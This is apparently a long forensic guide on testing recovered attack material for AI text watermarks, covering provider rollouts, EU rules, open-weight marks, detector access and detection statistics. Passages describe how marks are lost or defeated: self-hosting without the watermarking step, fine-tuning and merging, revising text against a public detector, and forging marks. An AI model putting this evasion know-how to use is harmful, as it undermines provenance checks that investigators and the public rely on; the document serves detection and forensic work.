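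Companies that have not signed the 2026 Code must still obey Article 50(2) if they operate in the EU. They may use other methods, but must be able to show that these meet the law's requirements. Amazon says its Nova creative models have built-in watermarking, but these models produce visual content (AWS, *Amazon Nova Creative Models now available in Europe*, 2025). There is no public evidence that Amazon marks the text of its own language models. But Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services both deliver marked text when a customer uses them to run Claude, so the cloud company's name alone doesn't reliably show whether text is marked.

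Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026, the day after the deadline, that every provider on the EU market now had to mark all the text, images, audio and video it generates. So far, there is no public sign that any of the ten remaining providers launched a text watermark to meet the deadline, so the legal requirement alone does not show that a text from 3 December carries a mark.

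A provider might also mark text without announcing it, as Google seems to have done with its API, so m is unknown rather than 0 for these ten providers. If the laboratory has no detector for the unannounced watermark, r is 0 and the value of m doesn't affect what a negative result shows.

### Chinese and Californian rules

In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have a "Yes" for text marking. The entry refers to a Chinese national standard from 2025 that requires explicit labels on AI-generated content, including text, so it doesn't contradict the lack of evidence for a watermark. The standard specifies the label's position, content and size.

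Such a label is a notice for human readers, separate from the model's choice of words. If someone copies only the protocol into a new document, that document won't contain the notice, and a detector will have nothing to find. Investigators may still find the notice in a screenshot or an exported chat, where they can read it without a detector. Hindustan Times reports that the makers of open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, have not added statistical watermarks.

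California's AI Transparency Act, known as SB 942, took effect in the same week as the European rule, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only in images, video and audio, so it does not require any provider to watermark plain text. Of the Chinese, Californian and European rules, only the European ones push providers toward a mark that stays with the words when someone copies them.

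### The providers compared

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026. "No public evidence found" refers to a statistical watermark in the provider's own text.

| Provider | Text watermark | Start date | Regions and products | Exceptions and gaps | Signed the 2026 Code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, SynthID-Text | Gemini app and website: May 2024. API: confirmed on 19 August 2026, start date unpublished | No regional limit announced. Gemini app and website, API, AI Studio, Antigravity | No specific answer on Vertex AI or structured output | Yes | Axios; *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* |
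| Anthropic | Yes, a version of SynthID-Text | New models: at launch, from 2 August 2026. Older models: added by early December 2026 | Worldwide. Claude apps, API, Claude Code, Cowork, Tag and three cloud partners | Six older models at non-default sampling settings | Yes | Anthropic; United Nations University |
| OpenAI | Yes, textGrain | API: 5 October 2026. ChatGPT and Codex: gradually after that date | ChatGPT and Codex: EU, by default. API: worldwide, opt-in | Eligibility criteria and API models unpublished | Yes | Rijo |
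| Microsoft | No public evidence found | – | – | Option for images, video and audio. Claude text through Microsoft Foundry carries Anthropic's mark | Yes | Microsoft; Anthropic |
| Meta | No public evidence found | – | – | Marks images | Yes | Future of Life Institute; European Commission |
| Mistral | No public evidence found | – | – | – | Yes | European Commission |
| Cohere | No public evidence found | – | – | – | Yes | European Commission |
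| Amazon | No public evidence found | – | – | Marks output of its visual models. Claude text through AWS carries Anthropic's mark | No | AWS; Anthropic |
| xAI | No public evidence found | – | – | – | No | Future of Life Institute |
| DeepSeek | No public evidence found | – | – | Visible label under Chinese rules | No | Hindustan Times; Future of Life Institute |
| Alibaba | No public evidence found | – | – | Visible label under Chinese rules | No | Future of Life Institute |
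| Moonshot | No public evidence found | – | – | – | No | European Commission |
| Z.ai | No public evidence found | – | – | Visible label under Chinese rules | No | Future of Life Institute |

### Dating a text against the table

The date to compare with the table is the day the model generated the text. The date of the attack can be misleading, because someone who attacks in January 2027 may have collected the material the previous summer. If the provider was not yet marking that model's output at the time of generation, the text has no watermark, and the provider can't add one to the suspect's copy afterwards.

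A chat history usually gives the best date, because it records when each answer arrived. File dates are weaker evidence. The last-modified date shows when someone last saved the document, perhaps months after pasting in the text, and copying a file to another device can change its creation date. An older backup or an email attachment may show that the text existed by a certain day. If the text refers to a recent event, it was written after that event.

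Suppose investigators in Germany recover a long protocol in January 2027, and ChatGPT is the only chatbot they can connect to the suspect. If the suspect generated the text in September 2026, m is 0 for ChatGPT, and a negative result from OpenAI's detector has no weight. If the text dates from late October, m is uncertain because the rollout was still under way. If it dates from late December, m should be fairly high, provided the text met OpenAI's unpublished criteria. A suspect who used ChatGPT in Britain would probably have received unmarked text on all three dates.

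Often the evidence gives only a range of dates. The investigator can then multiply m by the probability that the text dates from after the provider began marking. In the invented example from the previous section, provider A marked 80% of such text, s was 0.3, and a negative result lowered the probability from 50% to 41%. If there is a one-in-four chance that the suspect generated the protocol after A began marking, m falls to 0.2 and s to 0.075. The same negative result lowers the probability from 50% to only 48%.

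Attack materials may also contain text from several dates. A plan that someone kept adding to from June to December 2026 could have unmarked Claude passages at the beginning and marked ones at the end. If earlier drafts survive, the laboratory can date each passage and test the recent ones separately, provided they are long enough. Testing the whole file at once would mix marked and unmarked text and weaken the signal.

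Providers change which text they mark, and they don't always leave a record of what they marked before. Anthropic says it will update its page on marking, and the current list of models doesn't show what the list contained in September. Anyone who may have to defend a value of m in court should save a dated copy of the provider's documentation and ask the provider in writing whether it was marking that model's text, in that product and country, on the day in question.

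## Open-weight and self-hosted models

A provider's start date matters only if the provider was running the model. Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other developers have also published models that anyone can download, and a person who runs one of these chooses the software that picks the tokens. For text produced this way, m is almost always 0. An investigator should therefore expect a negative result from Google's, Anthropic's or OpenAI's detector, and that result is no evidence against the suspect having used such a model.

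### Why the watermark stays behind

A downloaded model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine the probability of each token. Separate software adds the three companies' watermarks only afterwards, when it draws a token. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone who downloads the weights also chooses how to draw the tokens, and can leave out the watermarking step.

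Most people who self-host a model produce unmarked text without ever thinking about watermarks, because common programs for running a model at home draw tokens at random by default. Google's SynthID-Text code is public, so a hobbyist could add a watermark with their own key, but Google's detector would not find it.

### Building a mark into the weights

A developer can instead change the weights before publishing them, so that the model is more likely to produce text with a secret pattern. Anyone who runs the model with ordinary software then gets watermarked text. This can make the text worse, so researchers look for changes that a detector can find but that do little harm to the model.

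One approach changes only the model's last layer, which turns its internal representation of the text so far into a score for each token. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, add a fixed set of numbers to this layer, with roughly the following effect at each step:

1. The layer maps the text so far to a point, with texts of similar meaning close together.
2. The position of the point selects one of 254 secret lists, each holding about a quarter of the vocabulary. In practice, several lists are often partly active at once.
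3. The tokens on the selected list get slightly higher scores, so the software picks them more often.

To test a text, the detector compares the marked model with the unmarked original, which the developer keeps private. For each token, it divides the probability under the marked model by the probability under the original and takes the natural logarithm. A token with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 scores +0.41, and one with probabilities of 0.18 and 0.20 scores −0.11. Marked text should have a higher average score than unmarked text.

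Bakshi and colleagues tested 200-token passages from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two models with about 7 billion parameters each. On news text, the detector found more than 99% of the marked passages at a false-positive rate of 1%. On Python code, where the model has less freedom, it found 92% and 84% at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%. The typical score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so a threshold set on news articles may be too strict or too lenient for a laboratory protocol.

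Other methods train the model further. Earlier researchers trained models to imitate a watermarked model's output, but the models learned the watermark's secret rule imperfectly, and the detector still tested for the exact rule. When Xue and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B, the chance that the detector would score a marked text above an unmarked one fell from 99% to 84%.

Their own method, OpenMark, adapts the rule to what the model can learn. They train a small second network alongside the model. The network reads the preceding ten words and gives every possible next token a positive or negative value, and the model learns to favor tokens with high values. The detector runs the same network over a text and averages the values of the tokens that appear.

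OpenMark detected 92% of 200-token passages from Llama-3-8B at a false-positive rate of 1%. Xue and colleagues set the threshold on human-written web text. On other material, the detector wrongly flagged 1.06% of new human text, 1.28% of unmarked text from the same model and 0.82% of text from an unrelated one. They also gave three models separate marks, and each detector found 91% to 92% of its own model's text and flagged at most 1.3% of the text from the other two. A positive result could therefore point to a particular published model, but not to a person, since everyone who downloads the file gets the same mark.

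In a third design, the secret key is random noise that the developer adds to part of the weights. An earlier method, GaussMark, only adds this noise. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) also trains the model, rewarding it for text in which the detector finds a strong signal and penalizing it for a loss of quality. The detector calculates how the original weights would have to shift to make the text more probable, and measures how closely this shift lines up with the noise. If the text is unrelated to the key, the score follows a standard normal distribution. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false-positive rate of 1% for any kind of text, a guarantee that neither OpenStamp nor OpenMark offers.

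At that rate, MarkTune's detector found 96% of 200-token news passages from Qwen3-4B and 98% of those from Llama-2-7B, compared with 79% and 71% for GaussMark. It found 94% and 93% of long answers to questions. Investigators often won't have the prompt that produced the text, but none of these detectors needs it.

### How later changes affect these marks

Many people run a modified version of the model that the developer published. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, for instance in another language. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

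They also designed a mark to survive merging, based on a common type of watermark. In this type, a key and the preceding token select a favored quarter of the vocabulary, and the detector checks whether favored tokens appear more often than expected by chance. At each training step, they temporarily merged the model with its unmarked original and adjusted the weights so that the merged version would also produce the mark.

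The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate. All of them are for continuations of English news or web text, except OpenStamp's figures for answers to instructions.

| Method and model | As published | After quantization | After fine-tuning | After an equal merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp, Llama-2-7B | 99.8% | 100% | 100% on news, 70% on answers to instructions | – |
| OpenStamp, Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 99.8% on news, 45% on answers to instructions | – |
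| OpenMark, Llama-3-8B | 92% | 77–91% | 43% after 300 training steps, 17% after 1,500 | 28% |
| Scharff and colleagues' method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98% | – | 34–51% | 47% |

Quantization does little harm in these tests, which matters because many people who run a model at home use a quantized copy. Fine-tuning and merging do much more harm. Zhao and colleagues report that MarkTune keeps substantial detection power after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, but they call its detectability only "nontrivial" after quantization, pruning (which removes some of the weights) and merging.

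The figures don't show which method is best, because the models, training examples and merges differed. For example, OpenMark merged a marked model with an unmarked one, while Scharff and colleagues merged two versions of a marked model. After the latter merge, the detection rate with ordinary training was 35% on English text and 8% on mathematics, compared with 47% and 53% with Scharff and colleagues' method.

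Detection also depends on the kind of text. After Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models on instructions and answers, the detector still found almost every mark in continuations of news articles, but missed 30% or 55% of those in answers to instructions. A protocol that someone got by asking a model is closer to an answer than to a news article. Scharff and colleagues found that marks were weakest in text like the fine-tuning data. After they fine-tuned on German examples, the detection rate was 17% for German text and 34% for English. So if a suspect used a specialist version of a marked model, d could be low for the text that interests the investigators.

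The models in these tests have at most about 14 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions. Scharff and colleagues consider it straightforward in principle to apply their method to larger models. They may well be right, but they tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Whether any published model has such a mark

There is no public evidence that any widely used open-weight model comes with a watermark in its weights, and Hindustan Times reports that the makers of these models have not added statistical watermarks. Bakshi and colleagues published watermarked copies of four popular models, mainly to encourage developers to watermark their own. They say their method doesn't suit a model whose original weights are already public. Anyone can still download the unmarked originals of all four models.

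If developers started watermarking their open-weight models now, the copies people already have would not change. Those copies would still produce unmarked text for as long as someone kept the files.

A developer could have marked a model without announcing it, so if investigators find a model on a suspect's computer, it is worth asking its developer whether it is marked. Until the developer helps, the laboratory cannot run the test and r is 0, because each detector needs something the developer keeps private, such as the original weights, the second network or the key.

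### What the EU Code asks of open-weight models

The EU's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) proposed a firm commitment for signatories who release open-weight models to build marks into the weights during training, to help other companies that build services on those models. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, pointed out that the draft asked for this even though the AI Act exempts open-weight models from some of its rules. The draft's glossary conceded that such a mark has limited security because the download contains the key in some form.

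The commitment was gone by March 2026. The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) made the parts that went beyond the AI Act voluntary, and only encouraged model developers to add marks. The final Code of June 2026 keeps this softer wording. Slaughter and May (2026), another law firm, calls it a significant change from the first draft and explains that Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, not to the models inside them.

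A developer can therefore follow the Code and still publish unmarked weights. Meta and Mistral signed it, for example, but that is no reason to expect a mark in text from a downloaded Llama or Mistral model. Even the first draft's version would have bound only companies that chose to sign.

### Companies that host open-weight models

Many people use open-weight models through a chatbot or an API from a company that runs the model on its own servers. This host controls the software that picks the tokens, so it can add a watermark even if the model's developer did not. The same model can then produce watermarked text at one host and unwatermarked text at another host or on someone's own computer.

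The EU's marking duty generally covers a host that offers its own chatbot in the EU. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the host remains responsible even if it relies on another company's mark. For most open-weight models, the developer has supplied no mark, so the host has to add its own or buy one. It is unclear how many hosts have done so. A small host may not know about the duty, and one without EU customers may have no reason to add a mark.

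For a hosted model, m is therefore unknown until someone asks the host. The investigator needs to know which model produced the text, whether the software was adding a watermark that day, who holds the key, and whether the company provided the text or only rented out the hardware. Someone who installs a model on a rented server chooses the software, just as they would at home, so the rental company's watermark policy is irrelevant.

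A host may also have account details, payment records or stored conversations, any of which could be more informative than a watermark test.

### How much probability to give open-weight models

Investigators need a value of u for this source, and usage figures are a rough starting point. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were handling about a third of its traffic. That share is probably too high for the general public, because most people who want a chatbot use ChatGPT or another well-known app, while OpenRouter's customers compare models and prices. The figure also leaves out models that people run on their own computers, which nobody can count reliably.

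Someone trying to get help with an attack probably has a higher u than an ordinary user. Some people choose an open-weight model to hide what they are doing, and others may turn to one after a well-known chatbot refuses. Without evidence about the suspect's habits, any value of u from 0.1 to 0.5 seems defensible.

The table shows how much this choice matters. It uses the earlier invented example, in which providers A and B mark 80% of their text and each detector finds 75% of the marks. It assumes that the laboratory ran both detectors and found no marks, that no open-weight model adds a mark, and that the probability of AI authorship was 50% before the tests.

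| u for open-weight models | s | Probability of AI authorship after the tests | Share of the remaining AI hypothesis that involves an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 32% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 34% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 41% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 47% | 91% |

The probability of AI authorship after the tests varies by only nine percentage points across the range from 0.1 to 0.5, but the last column changes much more. At 0.5, an investigator who still suspects AI should spend most of the remaining effort looking for an open-weight model, while at 0.1 the two well-known providers are still the better lead.

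Evidence from the case should soon replace the starting value of u. Model files often take up many gigabytes, and the programs that run them leave folders and settings behind. Finding any of these would raise u, as would finding an account with a host or a server rental company. A suspect who had only an old phone is very unlikely to have run a large model on it, but could still have used a hosted one.

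### Whether weaker models matter less

Open-weight models are generally less capable than the best closed ones, but the gap is small, so it is a weak reason to think that they matter less in a serious attack and that u should be low. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, but the best open-weight models still seem to be months behind, not years. After a year of preparation, an attacker could download a model as good as the best closed one available at the start.

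The argument is stronger for models that can run on an ordinary laptop. These are much less capable than the largest open-weight models, which need expensive hardware. Most people would have to rent a server or use a hosting service to run the largest models, and either could leave records. If investigators can rule out both, the relevant comparison is with what small models can do.

A very capable model is no help to an attacker if it refuses to answer. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, described earlier, Claude refused far more often than an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The tests didn't measure whether the answers were correct or useful, so they don't show that the open-weight model would have been more help in a real attack. Still, the difference in refusals shows that someone could have practical reasons to choose a weaker model.

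The argument is also more relevant to whether an attack depended on AI than to whether AI wrote the recovered text. A small model can often translate a protocol or turn rough notes into a tidy list, because these tasks take far less ability than solving a difficult technical problem. Low capability is therefore a poor reason to rule out an open-weight model as the writer.

A document containing a correct solution that no open-weight model could have produced at the time would be a better reason to shift u toward the closed providers, and their negative tests would then count for more. But the solution could also have come from a skilled person or a published source, so it would not be evidence of AI authorship on its own. To judge whether an open-weight model could have produced it, investigators would need experts who know both the subject and what the models of that date could do.

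## Getting the recovered text tested

Two of the four probabilities behind a negative result depend on the laboratory's own work. Its choice of detectors determines r, and it can measure d, the chance that a detector finds the watermark in text like the recovered text. Neither step helps if the copy it receives no longer contains the words the model chose.

### Start from the original file

The laboratory should test the characters in the file from the suspect's phone, laptop or chat export, rather than a version that someone retyped, scanned or summarized for the case file. Each token's score depends on that token and the ones before it. Google's published experiments used the previous four, so one wrong token can spoil five scores. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that Xiang Li, who helped write OpenAI's technical report on textGrain,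 makes the same point about that watermark.

Suppose scanning software misreads one token in 50, at random. A score survives only if five tokens in a row are right, so 90% of the scores survive. With one error in 20 tokens, 77% do. A careful typist who corrects the spelling can also destroy scores, as can a word processor that replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones. A summary replaces nearly all the words, so testing it gives almost no evidence about the original.

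Under the European Commission's Code, signatories should use marks that survive printing, scanning and the substitution of lookalike characters, but only as far as is technically feasible. A scanned page is therefore still worth testing if it is the only copy. Two people can transcribe it separately, keeping any mistakes in the original, and compare their versions. If there are several digital copies, the best one to test is usually the earliest, such as the answer in the chat history.

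### Separate the passages before testing

Mixing text from different writers can hide a watermark. For example, a watermarked model might write 200 tokens of a 1,000-token plan and the suspect might write the rest. The model's passage averages 0.52 and the suspect's text 0.50. Tested alone, the passage is above the 0.515 threshold for 200 tokens. The whole plan averages 0.504, below its threshold of about 0.507, so the detector reports no watermark.

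Investigators should divide the text wherever they have evidence of a change of author or date. They should also set aside the suspect's own questions in a chat log and anything copied from a published manual. Shorter passages are harder to test, so they should not divide the text further than the evidence supports. They should settle the divisions before seeing any results, because repeatedly trying new ones will eventually produce a false alarm.

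### Ask each provider for access

The next step is to list every provider whose mark could be present, given the suspect's accounts and the date, place and product. Each provider's mark needs its own test, because a detector finds only marks made with its own key, and a negative result does not rule out marks from other providers. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) lists separate watermarks in use at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Meta's release, TextSeal.

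Images are easier to test because OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao have adopted Google's SynthID for media, so one detector can check for all of their watermarks. No such arrangement exists for text, and access to detectors currently differs from company to company.

Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview. Eligible organizations, including law enforcement, regulators, the media and independent researchers, can request access through an online form. Anthropic's public Content Checker reads only the signed notes attached to files.

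OpenAI accepts applications to use its detector from researchers and expert organizations and decides case by case. Rijo reports that the detector shows only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal prompts. A police laboratory might qualify as an expert organization, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't make this clear. The company also plans to publish textGrain's code, but a laboratory can't use the code to test ChatGPT text without OpenAI's key.

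**Google** has no public or self-service tool for checking text from the Gemini API, according to its latest reply in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*. It is developing text support for a detection service on Google Cloud but has given no release date. Investigators would have to ask Google to run the test or arrange access.

Two of Google's public tools could easily mislead a laboratory. The open-source SynthID-Text detector works only with the user's own keys, so it would almost certainly return a negative result for text from Gemini. The SynthID Detector website, which Google opened to everyone in October 2026, checks images, video and audio, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public*. If someone uploads a photograph of a printed protocol, the website tests only the photograph and does not check the printed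 text for a watermark.

All three companies have signed the Code, which gives police a good basis for a request. Signatories promise law enforcement free access to their detectors, with no limit on the number of requests. They may withhold text detectors from the general public while these remain less reliable, but must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including police. The promise isn't expressly limited to police in the EU, but the Code concerns detectors made available there, so a force elsewhere may have to negotiate.

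A recovered weapons protocol is also dangerous to send to anyone. The Code lets signatories use submitted text only to look for marks, apart from narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse, and requires them to delete it immediately afterwards. Investigators should still agree on secure handling before uploading anything. Providers may supply a detector as software, which would let a laboratory keep the text on its own computers, but the Code doesn't require this.

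The provider deletes the text, so the laboratory has to keep an exact copy of what it submitted. It should also ask for the result in the signed form that the Code provides for, which includes the time, an identifier for the detector and a hash of the text. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered a character. A court can then check that the result belongs to the exhibit.

Old cases should remain testable too. If a signatory replaces its detector, the new one must still find earlier marks. If it shuts its detector down without a replacement, it must hand the detector to the regulators who enforce the AI Act.

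### What changes in February 2027

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that people don't have to try every provider's detector in turn. Freshfields summarizes the four ways to comply:

- a standard access method that sends a query to the right detectors
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories
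- another solution that works comparably well

The first and third would help most with a recovered protocol, since one request could reach several providers and raise r for all of them. A signpost in plain text would probably have to be another pattern in the words, which editing could also damage. None of the four would help with unmarked text. The deadline doesn't bind companies that haven't signed the Code.

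### Run known samples alongside the protocol

A negative result is weak evidence if the detector would have missed the watermark anyway. The laboratory should therefore test control samples, which are texts whose origin it already knows.

To get marked controls, it can ask the provider's model to write harmless texts that match the recovered passage in length, language and style. Instructions for servicing a pump or testing drinking water mix names, quantities and short commands much as a weapons protocol does, so nobody needs to generate anything dangerous. The model, product and settings should match the suspect's as closely as possible. If the recovered passage came from a scan, the controls should go through the same scanner and software.

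Laboratory methods published before 2022 and the suspect's own earlier writing are good unmarked controls. Whoever runs the detector shouldn't know which samples are controls and which is the exhibit.

The share of marked controls that the detector finds is an estimate of d. If it finds 15 of 20, the estimate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. With 75 of 100, the interval narrows to between 66% and 82%. If the detector finds none, the laboratory may have the wrong key or settings, or the detector may be unable to find the watermark in such text. Either way, its negative result on the exhibit has little or no weight.

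The test needs a larger number of unmarked controls because false positives are rare. Even if the detector flags none of 100 unmarked texts, its false-positive rate could be as high as 3%. Confirming a rate below 1% takes about 300 unmarked texts with no false positives.

The Code requires signatories to measure error rates on marked and unmarked text of varying length and subject. A laboratory should ask for these figures, which will usually come from far more samples than it could test itself. But those samples may not include anything much like the exhibit. If they don't, the laboratory's own controls are the better guide to d.

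### Record the tests that did not happen

The laboratory should record an entry for every provider on the list, including those whose detectors it couldn't run. For each completed test, the entry should give the date, the detector's version and threshold, the passage tested, the exact result and the detector's performance on controls. For each missing test, it should give the reason, such as a refused request or a detector that the provider doesn't offer.

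Suppose the suspect had accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the laboratory could run only Anthropic's detector. If the file contains just one sheet, marked "negative", a later reader may well assume someone checked for all three.

### False alarms from several detectors

Each additional detector can find another provider's mark, but it can also raise a false alarm. If five independent detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm on an unmarked text is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Testing four separate passages with all five detectors makes 20 tests and raises that chance to about 18%.

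A stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 0.2% for each detector, would bring the total for five tests back to about 1%, but it would also lower d and make a negative result less informative. It is usually better to keep the 1% threshold and, after any positive result, test another passage that probably came from the same source. If the tests are independent, an unmarked text has a one in 10,000 chance of testing positive both times.

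A lone positive is also more trustworthy if the suspect is likely to have used that provider. Suppose that, before testing, investigators see a 1% chance that the text carries a provider's mark, and the detector finds 75% of such marks. A positive result is then slightly more likely to be a false alarm than a real detection.

If all five detectors find no watermark, having run several tests does not weaken the evidence, because false alarms barely change the likelihood ratio of a negative result.

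### Whether detectors should be public

Getting access would take much less work if anyone could run every provider's detector. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander et al., 2026) makes a case for making at least part of each detector public. Platforms could then build other companies' detectors into their own checks, and people who receive messages from AI agents could verify where the messages came from. In a criminal case, a defense expert could repeat the laboratory's test. The Code doesn't name defense experts among the groups with guaranteed access, although one who works at a university might qualify as a researcher.

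The usual objection to a public detector is that it lets people check whether a mark is gone. An attacker could keep revising a text until the detector found nothing. The laboratory's controls would not reveal this, because they measure how often the detector finds marks in text that nobody has screened. If the attacker kept only a version in which the same detector had already found no mark, d is 0 for that text, however well the detector does on the controls.

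In tests by Milis and colleagues, a detector that gave only a yes-or-no answer made removing the mark somewhat more successful and let attackers make smaller changes to the text. But rephrasing already removed most marks without any detector, so the added harm was limited. A detector that showed a score for every token was much riskier. It also let attackers forge marks, which hardly ever worked with a yes-or-no answer. *DHMark* (2026) explains that if the public test also lets outsiders forge marked text, a positive result no longer proves that the provider's model wrote the text.

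As a compromise, Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys, one public and one secret. The software picks one of the keys at random for each token, so untouched text should score about the same under both, apart from chance. Someone who uses the public detector to guide their changes mostly affects the public score, and the provider can test whether the gap between the two scores is too large to be chance.

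The tampering test caught most of the forgeries in the main experiments, but it worked less well against forgers who deliberately kept the gap small. It also adds false alarms, because unmarked text can fail either the watermark test or the tampering test. If each test has a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the combined rate is about two in 1,000.

OpenAI has a different reason for keeping its text detector off the public web, which is that missed marks and false positives could mislead people. Forensic laboratories reduce that risk with training and control samples, but most people would have neither.

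For police, the case for public detectors is fairly weak, because the Code already promises them access and attackers could use a public detector too. A split key would help attackers less, since text that only just passes the public test usually still fails the provider's full test. But the public half is a weaker test, so a laboratory using it alone would have a lower d and would still need the provider to run the full test.

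## How often a detector misses the mark in short or technical text

A laboratory can run the right detector on an exact copy of watermarked text and still find nothing. How often this happens depends mainly on how many places in the text could reasonably have been worded differently. Short texts have fewer such places than long ones, and technical prose usually has fewer per page than ordinary prose, so detectors tend to miss the watermark more often in both.

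### Counting the free choices

Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives an example paragraph of 55 words in which the model could easily have used a similar word in only eight places. Under a secret key, some of the alternatives count as matches. Seven of the eight words match in the marked version, compared with four in an unmarked version.

If a detector checks eight word choices in a paragraph, and each has an even chance of matching the watermark by luck, an unmarked paragraph will have at least seven matches 3.5% of the time. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% therefore can't report a watermark when it finds seven. Four such paragraphs together would have 28 matches out of 32, and only about one unmarked text in 100,000 would have at least that many. The longer text gives stronger evidence because the detector has more choices to count, even though the watermark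 is no stronger.

A choice between two equally likely tokens has one bit of entropy, but real choices are rarely that even. If one token has a 99% chance, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, so it takes about 12 such choices to match the entropy of one even choice. Sander and colleagues show that entropy limits the evidence from every watermark that preserves the model's probabilities. The key removes some of each token's entropy, and the detector cannot get more evidence from a token than the key removed.

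### How detection grows with length

Rijo reports an 80% detection rate for OpenAI's textGrain watermark in 200-token passages, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. That figure comes from answers to psychology questions. With the same false-positive target, the detection rate was about 95% for 400-token passages.

A simple model helps extend these figures to other lengths. Suppose each marked token adds the same small amount, on average, to the detector's total score. Over T tokens, the total rises in proportion to T, but the typical size of chance variation grows only with √T because random movements up and down partly cancel out. The signal, which is the rise divided by the typical chance variation, therefore grows with √T, so a text has to be four times as long for its signal to double.

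For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of unmarked text. If c is the signal per token, then

detection rate = Φ(c√T − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. A rate of 80% at 200 tokens means that c√T is 3.17. At 400 tokens it would be 4.48, which gives a detection rate of 98%. If constrained wording halves c, the rate falls to 23% at 200 tokens and 47% at 400.

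The table shows the model's predictions for other lengths. The last column uses the earlier invented example, in which the laboratory ran only provider A's detector and the probability of AI authorship before the test was 50%.

| Length | Detection rate, ordinary wording | Detection rate, half the signal per token | Probability of AI authorship after a negative result, half the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
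| 50 tokens (about 40 words) | 23% | 6% | 49% |
| 100 tokens (75 words) | 47% | 11% | 49% |
| 200 tokens (150 words) | 80% | 23% | 48% |
| 400 tokens (300 words) | 98% | 47% | 45% |
| 800 tokens (600 words) | over 99% | 80% | 40% |

A negative result on a short technical note is therefore almost worthless, even when the provider probably marked the text. The figures for the two shortest lengths are also the least certain, because OpenAI's results include no passage shorter than 200 tokens (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). The EU's Code also lets providers leave text of up to 200 tokens unmarked.

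A detector can miss fewer watermarks if it tests short texts together. It would detect the mark in 23% of marked 50-token messages tested separately, but over 99% of the time if it scored ten of them as one 500-token text. This only works if the messages probably came from the same model. If only five of the ten were marked, the detection rate for the combined text would be about 57%.

### Why the average hides weak passages

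The statistical model predicts 98% at 400 tokens, but OpenAI found about 95%. They probably differ because the statistical model uses the same signal per token for every passage, while real passages vary in how much freedom they leave the language model.

A small group of passages with a weak signal could explain the gap. Suppose nine in ten passages have a slightly stronger signal than the model assumed, and the tenth has a signal half as strong as the others. The average detection rates would then be 80% and 95%, as OpenAI reported. But at 400 tokens the detector would find 99% of the strong passages and only 53% of the weak ones, which would account for about nine in ten of the misses. Other mixtures would fit the two figures equally well. An investigator with a single document needs to know which group it resembles, and an average over psychology answers can't show that.

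The average detection rate also varies slightly from one test to another. Desmarais reports that in OpenAI's separate editing tests, the rate for 400-token passages was 92% before any edits.

OpenAI says detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words, but its text gives no percentage. *ChatGPT začne do textů ukrývat neviditelný vodoznak*, a report in the Czech newspaper e15, gives a rate of only about 60% for 400 tokens, probably taken from OpenAI's chart. If that figure is right, the square-root model implies about 31% at 200 tokens, so halving the signal is slightly too pessimistic for mathematics.

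Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* lists both cooking recipes and mathematics as hard to detect. Recipes would be the closest of these subjects to a laboratory protocol, but Rijo, e15 and iDNES.cz's *ChatGPT bude v EU označovat své výstupy. Konec podvádění s AI?* mention only mathematics, so the claim about recipes needs confirmation from OpenAI.

Detection rates may also depend on language. Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU* gives rates of 42% to 69% for unedited text in European languages other than English. It doesn't make clear where the range comes from or how long the passages were, so the range shouldn't be used as a value for d, but it is a reason to run control samples in the language of the recovered text.

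### How textGrain spends entropy

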